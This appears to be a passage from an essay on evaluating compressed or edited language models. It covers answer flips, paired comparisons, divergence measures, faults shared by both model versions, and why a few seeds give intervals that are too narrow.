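Two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted *flips*, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in compressed language models. Six ways of storing the weights at lower precision changed accuracy on seven benchmarks by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

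Gains can nearly cancel losses, even though a wrong answer may change to another wrong one, because compression changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices, which tends to be small when the model is wrong. In a 4-bit version of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, 8.7% of the right answers and 16.9% of the wrong ones changed. If the original model had answered 550 of 1,000 questions correctly, the compressed version would lose about 48 of those. About 76 of the 450 wrong answers would change, and if half of those became right, it would gain 38. Accuracy would fall by one point, although 86 answers would have flipped between right and wrong.

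The accuracies of a model and its edited version set only wide limits on how many answers the edit spoiled. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show that if two models are each right on 60% of the questions, the share both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. They recommend reporting that share alongside the two accuracies.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that rounding often causes flips even when the model hasn't changed. They also think Dutta and colleagues gave up on accuracy too soon, because a drop of one or two points can be strong evidence of damage if the evaluator analyses the answers question by question. Using a one-sided McNemar's test, they confirmed a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama model. The probability of a drop at least that large occurring by chance was about 0.00002.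 They could detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

The simple answer to the objection about rounding is to subtract the flips in a placebo run. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the program or changing the software or the batches. McNemar's test can't replace the flip count, because it detects only a net loss and would miss an edit that spoils 5% of the answers and repairs another 5%.

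Whether balanced flips are harmful depends on how the model is used. A student taking a quiz may not care which questions the model gets wrong, but a company that has built a procedure around particular answers will. Dutta and colleagues also found that compressed models with more flips gave worse replies in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4. This suggests that flips can be a sign of damage that the multiple-choice score doesn't reflect.

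An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can estimate the number of changed tokens without generating any text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies on the same texts. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation distance between the original's and the copy's predictions. The median ratio of these two quantities was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29.

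The Kullback–Leibler divergence was a less reliable guide, because it grows roughly with the square of a change in probability. In a text of 100 yes-or-no tokens, an edit that moves every probability from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a total divergence of about 0.02. An edit that moves one probability from 0.60 to 0.70 and leaves the others alone gives about the same total. With stable shared noise, however, the first edit changes an average of one token per text, while the second changes an average of one token in every ten texts. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressed models on different texts, using pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The divergence was lower for the model with more changed tokens in 11% of these cases, compared with 1% for total variation. Evaluators who report the divergence should therefore also report the total variation distance.

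All of these mistakes come from discarding the pairs and keeping only the totals. Pairing fixes them, and independent noise makes them worse by adding chance flips.

### Faults that both models have

A paired comparison measures the difference between two models, so it doesn't show what they have in common. One of the models that Li and Kasneci steered complied with 24.5% of the disguised harmful requests before steering. An intervention that didn't change this rate would pass a comparison with the original, but the model would still be unsafe.

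Sharing the noise makes a fault that the edit left unchanged harder to notice. Suppose both models give a harmful answer to some request on 10% of draws. With independent noise, 18% of the pairs would contain one harmful answer and one harmless one, so an evaluator reading the pairs that differ would soon find the problem. With shared noise, the two answers always match, so the evaluator sees no differing pairs and may never read a harmful answer.

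The choice of questions can cause the same problem. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, since they add computation without helping to detect a loss. One of their selection methods cut a large benchmark nearly in half and kept most of the flips. This is good advice for detecting damage, but the discarded questions will include many that both models reliably get wrong, so the shortened test isn't suitable for deciding whether a model is good enough to release.

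Disagreement between near-copies is also a weak sign of error. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested whether a small model is more likely to be wrong when a lower-precision copy of it gives a different answer. The disagreement predicted errors no better than the model's own uncertainty did. Presumably, copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, while models from different families share fewer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that disagreement with a model from another family helps identify wrong answers, even when the two models are the same size. An evaluator could run a third, unrelated model on the same prompts and examine the cases where it disagrees with both versions.

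A paired comparison may mislead because the test itself is flawed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* examines reports that training with random or incorrect rewards improves mathematical reasoning. These gains appeared mostly in Qwen2.5 models and seldom in others such as Llama, and the paper attributes the unreliable results to test questions that had leaked into the training data. Leaked questions could also hide damage from an edit, because if both versions have memorized the answers, their scores will match even though the edited model reasons worse.

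The main remedy is to score each output on its own before comparing them, and to report each model's failure rate as well as the difference. The outputs already exist, so the only extra work is scoring them. An independent comparison that reports only a difference has the same problem.

### A narrow interval from a few seeds

An evaluator who runs five seeds and gets nearly the same result on each will report a narrow interval. That interval reflects only variation across seeds, so it can be much too narrow for a broader claim.

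In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on sets of mathematics problems, including the 30 problems of AIME'24. The standard deviation of a model's score across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points.

They then re-evaluated several models that developers had made by further training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows each model's average accuracy over ten seeds and the standard deviation between seeds.

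| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. For Open-RS1 on AIME'24, the figures give a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +5 points. DeepScaleR did improve, with an interval of about 3 to 14 points. FastCuRL's gain was smaller on the following year's problems, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign that its developers had fitted it to the older test.

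Lucky seeds probably don't explain all of the shrinkage, because the original Open-RS evaluation had already averaged 32 answers per problem, according to the same study. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that prompts, software and sampling settings also affect scores, and that moving an Open-RS model to another computer cluster could change its score by up to 8 points. A developer who compares a new model with a published score for the old one mixes these effects into the apparent gain. A paired comparison avoids this problem by running both models under the same conditions.

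Choosing the seeds after seeing the results is worse than using too few. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best five of 20 seeds will average about 6 points too high. The evaluator should fix the seeds in advance and report the result for every one. Five seeds may be too few for a stable average. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can have different averages. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests.

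Claims about a training method also need more training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), results varied more between training seeds than between any of the training recipes. Confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would have taken about 40. The Connect Four models, whose results reversed from one training seed to another, had the same problem. Neither shared seeds nor independent noise can replace these extra runs.

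Some tests are more stable. *DERELAB* (2026) redrew its reasoning questions with 20 seeds and found that eight models' scores hardly changed. A single sampling seed can be enough for a claim about one finished model if there are many prompts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for example, fixes the seed at 42 in its steering experiments and relies on 617 test examples for precision. But one seed may give every prompt the same noise, as in the multiple-choice test where the answers in each pass leaned towards the same letter. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each prompt its own seed and using that seed for both models.
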